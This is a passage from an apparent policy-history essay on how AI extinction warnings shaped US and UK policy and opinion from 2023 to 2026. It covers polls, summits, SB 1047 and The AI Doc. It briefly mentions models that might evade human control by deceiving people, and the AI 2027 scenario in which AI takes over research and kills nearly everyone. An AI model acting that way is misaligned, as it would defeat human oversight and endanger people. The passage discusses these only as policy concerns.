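Other reports went further than Reed. *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023) reported that the film had "particularly alarmed" Biden, although Reed had not ranked it above the fake images or the cloned voices. The Blaze said the film had made Biden "even more determined to issue the order", but Reed did not mention the order in his published remark. Hagy and Jones called the film "a key factor" in their headline, but their article said that the order had been months in the making and that Biden was alarmed by AI before he saw the film.

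Some coverage treated the film as the cause of Biden's interest in AI or of the executive order itself. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* dated his interest to the screening, though its writer later conceded that the film was not the only thing that had convinced him. ComicBook.com's *Mission: Impossible - Dead Reckoning Made President Joe Biden Afraid of AI* stated outright that the film inspired Biden to issue the order. In an opinion column, Millard suggested that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise".

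Most of these articles quote Reed's sentence, so anyone who read past the headline could see that it did not support the claim. But the sentence is easy to misread. Reed's "if" clause was a joke about how worried Biden already was, and a writer who drops it implies that the film made him worried.

Critics used the exaggerated version against the policy. The American Family Association's *Biden's AI policy is based on a movie* (2023) quotes a commentator named Denton, who complained that American leaders took their ideas about AI from science fiction and were neglecting more important dangers than killer robots. But much of Biden's order dealt with privacy, fraud, discrimination, workers' rights and the labelling of AI-generated content, which have little to do with killer robots or the Entity.

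### What the summit and the order created

Sunak's summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and mentioned the difficulty of keeping such models in line with human intentions. They did not mention extinction, and the declaration did not oblige them to do anything.

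The governments also planned further summits in South Korea and France, and commissioned a report on the science of AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had signed the extinction statement, would lead the report. This arrangement was a modest version of the panel von der Leyen had asked for. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the purpose as seizing AI's opportunities while giving people "the peace of mind that we will keep them safe".

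The two new institutes were more substantial. Sunak announced the British one in his speech on 26 October. It grew out of the taskforce that Clifford had advised, and would examine the most advanced models with the companies' cooperation. Harris announced the American one on 1 November. It would write standards for testing models. It became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had been developing guidance on AI risk since before ChatGPT. Neither institute had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

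Biden's order legally required companies to report on their largest models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. Until officials wrote a more precise definition, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations.

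A common rule of thumb for language models shows what this threshold means:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is below the reporting threshold. Training it on twenty trillion would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶, so its developer would have to report it. No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order. Models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA might help someone design a pathogen, and he set their threshold a thousand times lower.

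The order comes closest to the subject of the extinction statement in its definition of these powerful models. It covers models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, evade human control by deceiving people, or help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. A company whose model seemed to have one of these abilities had to describe its training and report its test results, but it did not need permission to continue. The pause letter, by contrast, had called for training to stop.

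### Whether the warnings opened the policy window

John Kingdon's policy window requires a recognised problem, political will and a ready proposal, and many of the proposals were older than the alarm. In *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) reminded the San Francisco experts that his administration had proposed an AI bill of rights the previous October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The EU had drafted its law even earlier. The British government announced its taskforce in April 2023, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement.

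Levy attributes the new sense of urgency directly to ChatGPT, which he says "had stunned the world" and made it obvious that the United States had to speed up its regulation of AI. He does not mention warnings about extinction in his explanation. The demonstration Biden saw consisted of a chatbot and some fake pictures, which people could have shown him even if nobody had written an open letter.

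Political leaders also wanted to act. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and told his staff that they could not move "at a normal government pace". Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. Congress was still early in its debates, so the White House relied on voluntary promises and the president's existing powers. These were much quicker than passing a new law, which helps explain why so much happened before attention faded.

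The American policy window was therefore open before officials made their remarks that summer and autumn, and the film came even later. Harris's speech is better understood as an attempt to influence how the government used that window, much like the contests between groups that Thomas Birkland described.

The British case is less clear. There was no public plan for a summit before May, and Sunak announced one eight days after the statement. He focused it on the dangers of the most capable models, which were the signatories' concern, rather than on AI in general. If the warnings of 2023 caused any single government action, the summit is the best candidate. But the companies' heads had already raised existential threats with Sunak in private, and he had already seen the reaction to the pause letter and to Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. Eight days is also a short time to decide on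 an international summit, so his officials had probably been discussing one before the statement came out.

The warnings may have influenced how governments framed their response more than whether they acted. Without the warnings, governments would probably still have done something about ChatGPT, perhaps as a matter of privacy or consumer protection. But they might not have called their new bodies safety institutes or persuaded China to sign a declaration about catastrophic harm. Still, there was never a real opportunity to pass a federal law in the United States. The reporting duty therefore depended on an executive order that the next president could revoke, as Donald Trump did in January 2025.

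## What faded and what stayed, 2024 to mid-2025

By the time Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, fewer Americans said they were worried about AI wiping out humanity than in the spring of 2023. On 3 April 2023, five days after most newspapers reported the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It repeated the question several times over the next two years.

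| Date of survey | People asked | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023, new questionnaire | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 adult citizens | 15% | 24% | 39% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | – | – | 36% |
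| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |

Concern fell by ten percentage points between April 2023 and late 2024. YouGov gives a margin of error of about four points for the late-2024 survey. The first sample was so large that its margin is only about one point, even with an allowance for weighting. The margin for the difference between the two is therefore:

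√(4² + 1²) ≈ 4.1 points

The fall is more than twice that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its timing is less certain. The three-point drop that YouGov (2023) recorded by November could be due to chance, but the total drop of seven points that YouGov (2024) found by March 2024 probably was not. The share of people who were not very or not at all concerned rose by about half of those seven points, and the share who gave no definite answer rose by the rest.

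YouGov had not asked the question before the pause letter, so any half-life for the rise in concern depends on an assumed earlier level. If 30 per cent of Americans had been concerned beforehand, concern fell past the halfway mark of 38 per cent sometime between 11 and 20 months after the first survey. If only 20 per cent had been, the halfway mark would be 33 per cent, and concern never fell that far.

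Concern then rose again, from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025). If the two samples were about the same size, the margin of error for the difference is nearly six points, so the rise only just exceeds it. The June figure is also too close to the original 46 per cent to show that concern was still below its earlier level. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described the talk among American politicians that spring as more grounded than in spring 2023 and likely to last longer. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that includes human extinction, came out in April, but no evidence connects either the scenario or the political talk to the poll results.

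### Question order and wording

Earlier questions in the first April survey may have frightened people before they reached the one about extinction. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another quoted the pause letter on "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second survey within days. It moved the pause to later in the survey, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and included the option to answer that AI could not possibly cause it. Again, 46 per cent were concerned.

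That makes it unlikely that question order had a large effect. But YouGov changed several things at once, and the changes may have offset one another. For example, the second survey began with questions about when humanity might end, which could have been just as alarming as the pause letter.

Most of the later surveys covered only citizens, while the first covered all adults. Fewer than one in ten American adults are not citizens, so even if they were 20 points more worried than citizens, leaving them out would lower the overall figure by less than two points. The second April survey is also a fairer starting point, since it sampled citizens and mentioned the pause letter only after asking about extinction. The fall from that survey to the late-2024 one is still ten points, with a margin of error of about five.

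The new questionnaire seems to have had more effect on a question about policy. In the first survey, 69 per cent supported a six-month pause in some AI development. In the second, YouGov randomly split people into three groups. Support was 61 per cent with the original wording, 57 per cent when the question left out the letter, and 60 per cent when it also quoted the letter's critics. The wording made little difference, but the order of the questions, or the passing of a week, may have reduced support by eight points.

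People also become more concerned when a pollster names a cause. In the second survey, 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending at all, but more were concerned about AI ending it, and two-thirds about nuclear weapons doing so. In another survey by YouGov, only 41 per cent were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although nuclear weapons are a technology. Some people may express concern about almost anything on a list. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion wiping out humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes.

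Other wordings give very different totals. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey in which 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. People can easily agree that something could happen someday. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed participants at Harvard using the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. Before the event, 93 per cent of 89 participants agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and agreement afterwards was 96 per cent. There was hardly any room for the event to persuade them, because they had chosen to attend.

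The figure for AI is much lower when people have to choose among possible causes of human extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey, people chose up to three causes they thought most likely. Nuclear war got 55 per cent, climate change 34, a pandemic 26, an asteroid 22 and AI 16. Seven weeks earlier, 43 per cent had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Many of them evidently thought several other causes were more likely.

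Polls differ on which age group is more worried. In YouGov's second April survey, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Monmouth, which telephoned a random sample three months earlier, found older people more worried than younger ones. YouGov samples people who have signed up to take surveys, and they may be unusual in ways that weighting does not correct. This casts more doubt on the level of concern in any one year than on the trend, since YouGov used the same method throughout.

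### Why general unease lasted

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains a longer series, dating back to 2021, on the broader question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Date of survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
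| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The proportion who were more concerned jumped by 14 points in less than eight months and has hardly moved since. Pew introduced the question differently in 2021, but the two readings before the jump are almost the same, so this probably doesn't matter. Pew ran the December 2022 survey two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the jump coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, GPT-4, the open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's resignation. The surveys can't show how much each contributed.

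People can keep giving Pew the same answer while their reasons change, for example from fear of extinction in 2023 to fear of unemployment by 2025. In June 2025, YouGov found that 63 per cent of Americans were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio and 50 per cent about growing dependence on technology, but only 16 per cent about extinction. Between August 2024 and June 2026, the proportion who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 to 71 per cent. The rise in concern since 2021 is especially large among the young. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, up 24 points.

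Still, unease may have been less steady than it appears in Pew's figures. In YouGov's polls, the share of people who expected AI's effects on society to be negative fell from 42 per cent in March 2024 to 34 per cent that December, then rose to 40 per cent in March 2025 and 47 per cent in June. Fear of extinction dipped and recovered over the same period. Pew did not ask its question between August 2024 and June 2025, so it would have missed a dip that winter. The timing of the polls may therefore be part of the reason unease seemed to last while fear of extinction faded. It may not explain all of the difference, because YouGov's extinction figure had already dropped seven points by March 2024, while Pew's measure of unease was only one point lower in August 2024 than a year before.

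The share of working Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48 per cent in August 2024 to 31 per cent in June 2025. Concern about extinction had grown by then, so that increase evidently did not just reflect growing pessimism about AI in general.

None of this made AI an important issue for voters. When Gallup asked voters in September 2024 how much each of 22 issues would matter to their choice of president, AI was not on the list. The omission reflects Gallup's judgement about what voters cared about, which was probably right. A candidate could ignore extinction risk, or reverse a policy on it, without much fear of losing votes.

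### SB 1047 and Congress

Congress had lost interest in AI extinction risk well before the election. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed a federal body to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers from the most advanced models. The next month, a group led by Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer published a road map for AI legislation. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found that the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risks just once, in a note that some participants in a briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Romney didn't expect his proposal to pass that year because, he said, lawmakers move slowly.

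The single mention understates the senators' interest. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes another passage, which a search for "existential" would miss. In it, Schumer's group asked for an assessment of how likely AGI was and how large its risks would be, followed by a policy based on that assessment.

Hearings also turned to narrower subjects. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six AI oversight hearings held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The first three, all in 2023, covered general rules and legislation. The next two dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, and the last with the views of industry insiders. Leach found that witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry and used their accounts of AI to make some kinds of regulation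 look infeasible or even un-American. If so, the industry influenced what senators heard more than any film or open letter did.

California came much closer to a law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes as aimed largely at existential risk, though its text dealt with smaller disasters. Companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

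Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that rules for the most expensive models would give people false confidence while smaller models might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, and much of the industry is in California. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills around the same time, on subjects such as deepfakes.

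The veto shows how much the politics stream in John Kingdon's theory can depend on one person. Hawking and Musk's warnings in 2014 came with no bill for legislators to consider. Ten years later, California had a detailed bill with majorities in both chambers, but Governor Newsom rejected it. But he also appointed a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025, and he signed a narrower bill by Wiener that September.

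### Vance in Paris and the new names

Trump's revocation ended the legal duty to report on the largest models, less than fifteen months after Biden created it. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), from the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, describes a shift from oversight to deregulation and innovation. Three weeks after the revocation, Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

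Organisers had already dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name. The 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park was the AI Safety Summit, the one in Seoul in May 2024 was the AI Seoul Summit, and Paris hosted the AI Action Summit. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

The British institute changed its name three times. It began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce once "frontier AI" became a common term for the most powerful models, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few days after Vance's speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

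British ministers still seemed concerned about dangerous AI when they renamed the institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit therefore excluded some of the present harms that critics of the extinction statement wanted governments to address. The institute continued to study whether people could lose control of AI. In January 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that one of its research priorities was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control (Hansard, 2026).

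In Congress, competition with China had largely replaced safety as the main concern. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the debate of two years earlier "far more fear-based". It compared Senate hearings from 2023 and 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at both, proposing a licensing agency at the first and warning against making companies get approval before releasing models at the second. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes that some analysts consider the choice between regulation and innovation a false one.

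Fear of machines persisted in these debates, but some politicians used it to argue for building AI faster. On 25 June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, showed a House hearing a clip from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity. According to the transcript from U.S. Congress (2025), he described it as the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army. He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and said this "nightmare scenario" should be a wake-up call. His speech warned mainly about China controlling AI, rather than about AI that nobody controls, as in the film.

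### Mentions in Congress and Parliament

Nobody seems to have published a count of "extinction", "existential risk" or "superintelligence" in the Congressional Record or in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament. The available counts cover AI in general. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries rose 21.3 per cent, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, and had grown more than ninefold since 2016. The latest rise came even as Americans became less worried about extinction during 2024.

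Even these totals depend on some odd counting rules. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched the Congressional Record for "artificial intelligence" but not "AI", and counted each event once, however many people used the term. A senator who spoke for an hour about the dangers of "AI" without using the full term would not be counted, and a debate with twenty speakers could count the same as one passing remark.

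The nearest thing to a count of interest in very powerful AI comes from *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author used one language model to research the public statements of every member of Congress and another to score them. The post concludes that roughly 20 members, fewer than one in 25, take AGI seriously. They include Senator Bernie Sanders, who is also worried about safety, and Representative Rick Crawford, who is concerned only about losing an AI race and doesn't discuss existential risk. The author warns that the method is subjective and noisy, and the post gives a single total, so it doesn't show whether interest changed over time.

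A rising count of mentions in Hansard would be hard to interpret. The House of Lords discussed advanced AI or superintelligence at least four times in early 2026, on 8, 26 and 29 January and 3 February. Hansard records that Lord Fairfax opened the first debate by thanking ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for help with his speech. It also records Lord Hunt thanking ControlAI for its support three weeks later, when he asked about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. A graph of "superintelligence" in Hansard would show a sharp rise that month, at least partly because of ControlAI's campaigning. Birkland's work on how groups expand an issue would explain that rise better than a change in public opinion would.

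### What Downs and Baumgartner and Jones got right

Anthony Downs's cycle fits the American politics of 2024 and early 2025 well. The companies' objections to SB 1047 and the rise of China as the main concern look much like his third and fourth stages, when people realize what they would have to give up to solve the problem and then turn to another subject. The increase in YouGov's figures in June 2025 could be one of his occasional revivals, though a theory that allows for both declines and revivals is hard to refute.

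Pew's figures fit Downs's account less well. They jumped and then stayed up for three years, whereas his account predicts a decline to somewhat above the old level. But Downs was writing about attention, and Pew measured how people felt about AI when asked. People could remain uneasy about AI while hardly thinking about it, as they did with the environment in the 1970s.

Both theories predict that new institutions will outlast the alarm, and most did. More appeared while concern was falling. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists nine more safety institutes that governments pledged at Seoul in May 2024, including ones in Japan, France, Canada and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio's international report on AI safety came out in January 2025, nine days after Trump revoked Biden's order. The American and British institutes kept testing models under their new names, although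 the American institute's first director left in February 2025.

The things that vanished were easier to remove than the institutes. Trump could end the reporting duty with a signature, and organisers could easily rename a summit. An institute has employees, a budget and agreements with companies, and a new government may find its tests useful for other purposes. The institutes survived partly because both governments could present the same testing of models for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons as national security, which Vance had not attacked.

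Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones go further than Downs and claim that such bodies influence later decisions. The British record offers some support. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd answered a written question about superintelligence. She said the possibility "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the AI Security Institute's role in building an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Without the institute, ministers would have had to rely more on what companies and campaigners told them. In 2021 the government had also said it took the long-term risk seriously, but it had no such body to study it.

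Their theory explains the size of the change less well. They expected a new image of a problem to bring large, rapid shifts in policy, but the institutes could not stop a company from releasing a model, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety. The most abrupt change in American policy was the revocation. It followed a presidential election in which voters had hardly considered AI, though one could call it a second burst under a new image of AI as a race to win rather than a danger to contain.

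## A book, a documentary and a summer of AI incidents, mid-2025 to August 2026

In May 2025, three months after his speech in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors had published the scenario online on 3 April. *AI 2027* follows an imaginary American company whose AI systems gradually take over AI research. In one of the two endings, the company slows down and people keep control of the technology. In the other, it keeps racing a Chinese rival and the AI kills nearly everyone. A video about the scenario by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, later drew several million views on YouTube.

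Douthat asked Vance whether the government might pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on while the United States stopped. There is no sign that he then asked officials for a review, as Reagan had after watching *WarGames*. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as an example of policy that favours speed over reducing risk. The scenario may even have strengthened Vance's belief in speed, since a reader already worried about China could take it as a warning against coming second.

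### The book and the October statement

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that engineers train modern AI without designing its motives, so nobody can reliably choose what a superintelligent system will want. They also argue that almost any aim would give such a system a use for the resources people need to live, and that it would be able to take them. They want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligent AI, with inspectors monitoring even fairly small collections of advanced chips.

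The book reached the *New York Times* best-seller list, which ranks books without giving sales figures. A few thousand copies in a week can be enough for a place on it. Some of the praise came from former officials. Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, recommended the book. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was heading towards human extinction but allowed that his doubt might be a failure of imagination. No serving official seems to have changed a policy because of the book.

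On 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had advised Presidents Obama and Biden. More than 100,000 people eventually signed. Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one proposed a policy. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

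No government adopted the ban. The House of Lords discussed an international moratorium three months later, but the campaign group ControlAI had helped bring about that debate, so it is weak evidence that the statement influenced anyone in Parliament. Signing an online statement takes less than a minute, so the 100,000 signatures show that many people agreed, but not that they would call a legislator or change their vote.

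### *The AI Doc* and its audience

Much more is known about the reach of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, because distributors report box-office revenue. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the documentary with Charlie Tyrell while both were expecting children. *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (Silverstein, 2026) described the film's premiere at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January. Roher interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined.

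In the film, Roher first learns how AI works and how it might cause human extinction. His pregnant wife tells him to find hope, so he talks to optimists and then to the company heads, who do not reassure him. One interviewee is Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on *RogerEbert.com*, quotes him as saying that friends who work on AI risk think "their kids won’t see high school". Roher and Tyrell also cover suicides linked to ChatGPT, fake nude pictures, lost jobs and the environmental cost of data centres, so viewers who left the cinema more worried about AI may not have been more worried about extinction.

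*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March. According to The Numbers, it took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in all. At about $12 a ticket, the total represents about 106,000 people, or one American adult in 2,500. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. *An Inconvenient Truth* took about $24 million in 2006, when tickets cost roughly half as much, so its cinema audience was about 35 times larger. *The Day After* had almost a thousand times as many viewers as *The AI Doc*.

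Documentaries rarely do well in cinemas. Fortune (2026) reported that *Melania*, a film about the president's wife, opened on about $7 million, the best start for a documentary in 14 years, excluding concert films. *The AI Doc* took less than a tenth of that.

Takings fell by 62 per cent from the first week to the second, a half-life of less than a week, although the number of cinemas stayed the same. The last reported day was 9 April. The fall is weak evidence of how long viewers went on thinking about the film, since most films lose their audience quickly and this one went on sale for home viewing on 14 April. It later streamed on Peacock, which does not seem to have published viewing figures. The streaming audience could easily be larger than the cinema audience.

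Rotten Tomatoes' page for the film, *The AI Doc*, counted 89 per cent of 53 critics' reviews as positive and showed an audience score of 87 per cent, though neither score measures whether the film persuaded anyone. The *New York Times* critic found it often interesting but ultimately more confusing than clarifying, according to LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες*.

### A *Day After* for AI

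Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin had high hopes for the film. In *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast from the week of the film's release, Raskin said they had been calling for years for an AI equivalent of *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war. Harris credited that film with helping to create a mass movement against nuclear weapons and helping Reagan understand the human stakes, though the movement was already large by then and Reagan already dreaded nuclear war.

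Daniel Kwan, one of the producers of *The AI Doc*, pointed out another difficulty with the comparison. Nuclear war has one obvious worst case, which a film can show. AI affects so many parts of life that, he said, "you could make a million movies". The directors chose the story of two men about to become fathers, so the film gave audiences no single picture of catastrophe comparable to the destruction of Kansas City.

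Center for Humane Technology's *“The AI Doc” Opens Friday* directed viewers to a discussion guide and to a campaign called the Human Movement. The center's *The AI Doc*, a page for people who have seen the film, adds a report with seven principles and the laws and design standards that would put them into practice. The campaigners do not seem to have published how many viewers joined the Human Movement, which would be the most useful single figure for judging the film's influence.

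Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme about AI extinction, told Harris and the producer Ted Tremper that many people agree with such warnings, call them food for thought and walk away, and then "it kind of dissipates" (*Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*). Grant Jacobsen found that interest faded similarly among people who bought carbon offsets after Al Gore's film.

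The film met some scepticism at universities. Emerson College showed it on 16 March, according to the college's *Invitation*, and New York University showed it on 25 March, according to NYU Tisch's *Screening*. After a well-attended showing at Dartmouth on 28 May, a panel of professors agreed that the film amplified hype and anxiety, which they thought helped AI companies attract investment and contracts. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that the philosopher Susan Brison asked instead about growing inequality, and that the discussion then turned to graduates' job prospects and students who confide in chatbots. This was only one evening on one campus, but it shows how easily a film about extinction can lead to discussion of other subjects.

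### What happened in Washington

Nobody seems to have reported a special screening for members of Congress, but *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise* (Siskind and Gormely, 2026), published on 25 May, urged congressional staff to watch the film and argued that Congress must not stay passive. Leah Siskind and Thomas Gormely, of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also liked the film's question about keeping the most powerful models in American hands, which has more to do with China than with extinction.

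Many senators were getting more comfortable with AI that spring. A month after the film opened, VTDigger's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (2026) reported that over a dozen Democratic senators had described experimenting with chatbots, even though many in their party worried about jobs, the environment and human relationships. Angus King, an 82-year-old independent who sits with the Democrats, used one "all the time".

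Other legislators were frightened, but not necessarily because of the film. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Min describes a House roundtable on AI and American power, where members met company executives and academics. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, was concerned about the use of AI in the war with Iran and about its energy use, both of which she could have learned about from the news.

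### How to measure the film's effect

Nobody seems to have measured how *The AI Doc* affected its viewers, or published an analysis of searches around its release. An ordinary national poll could not have detected the effect of the cinema run. If the film had made an extra 20 per cent of its 106,000 cinema viewers worry about extinction, the national figure would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

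A randomised experiment could still work now that people can watch at home. Researchers would ask a sample about extinction and other AI risks, pay a random half to watch the film and the other half to watch something unrelated, and repeat the questions the next day and again some months later. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each half:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the proportion expected to be worried and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If about half would be worried anyway, detecting a rise of ten percentage points takes 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or 400 people in each group. If only half of those assigned to the film watched it, the average difference would shrink to five points and the number needed would rise to 1,600 per group. The researchers would need still more to allow for people dropping out before the last survey.

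Researchers could also apply Jacobsen's method for *An Inconvenient Truth* to the cinema run, comparing sign-ups to the Human Movement near the 786 cinemas with sign-ups further away, before and after 27 March. They would need the campaign's records, and with so few tickets sold per cinema, the difference might be too small to detect.

Comparing the country before and after the release would be much less reliable. In the same week, juries in California and New Mexico found Meta and Google liable for harm to young users. Harris also talked about AI on television and several podcasts, reaching people who never saw the film. Any rise in searches that week could have come from the trials or his interviews.

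### Opinion before September 2026

Americans had become more negative about AI by the time the polling company Gallup and Bentley University ran their 2026 survey, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Answer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good, all adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| AI does more harm than good, aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| AI will reduce the number of American jobs within ten years | 75% | 73% | 79% |

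Gallup conducted the earlier surveys on 8–15 May 2023 and 5–12 May 2025. If it ran the 2026 survey around the same time of year, the interviews came after *The AI Doc* had left cinemas and before the July attack on Hugging Face. In any case, the resignation post that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon wrote in September cannot have caused the change.

The eight-point rise among all adults only returned negative views of AI to their May 2023 level, when the pause letter and Hinton's resignation were recent news. Young adults were less negative than the average adult in 2023 but more negative in 2025, and their figure then rose another 11 points. Warnings about extinction were most prominent in 2023, so something else has probably been turning young adults against AI since then.

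Fear of job losses is the most likely reason people came to see AI as harmful. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14 to 5 per cent. A May poll by CBS News found that 65 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce jobs, according to *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk about making AI serve people*. These figures don't prove that fear for their jobs changed people's view of AI, because someone who has come to dislike AI for another reason may also become more pessimistic about its effect on work.

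The proportion of young people with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29 to 41 per cent. This could reflect resentment about jobs or a belief that companies are risking people's lives, but Gallup did not ask about extinction.

Data centres probably contributed too, though Gallup's figures don't measure how much. Chip Roy, a Republican congressman from Texas, said his constituents complained about the centres' noise and about competing with them for water. He thought people had a deeper fear about what AI meant for their children and communities. A data centre gives people with those worries something local to oppose, and they can fight its planning application without having an opinion on superintelligence.

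Pew's measure of unease rose by only two points in the year to June 2026, which is a reason not to overstate the change. People might have been uneasy all along and only recently decided that AI's harm outweighed the good. Between 2023 and 2025, Gallup's figure fell nine points while Pew's hardly moved, so the wording of the questions clearly affects the results.

### The attack on Hugging Face

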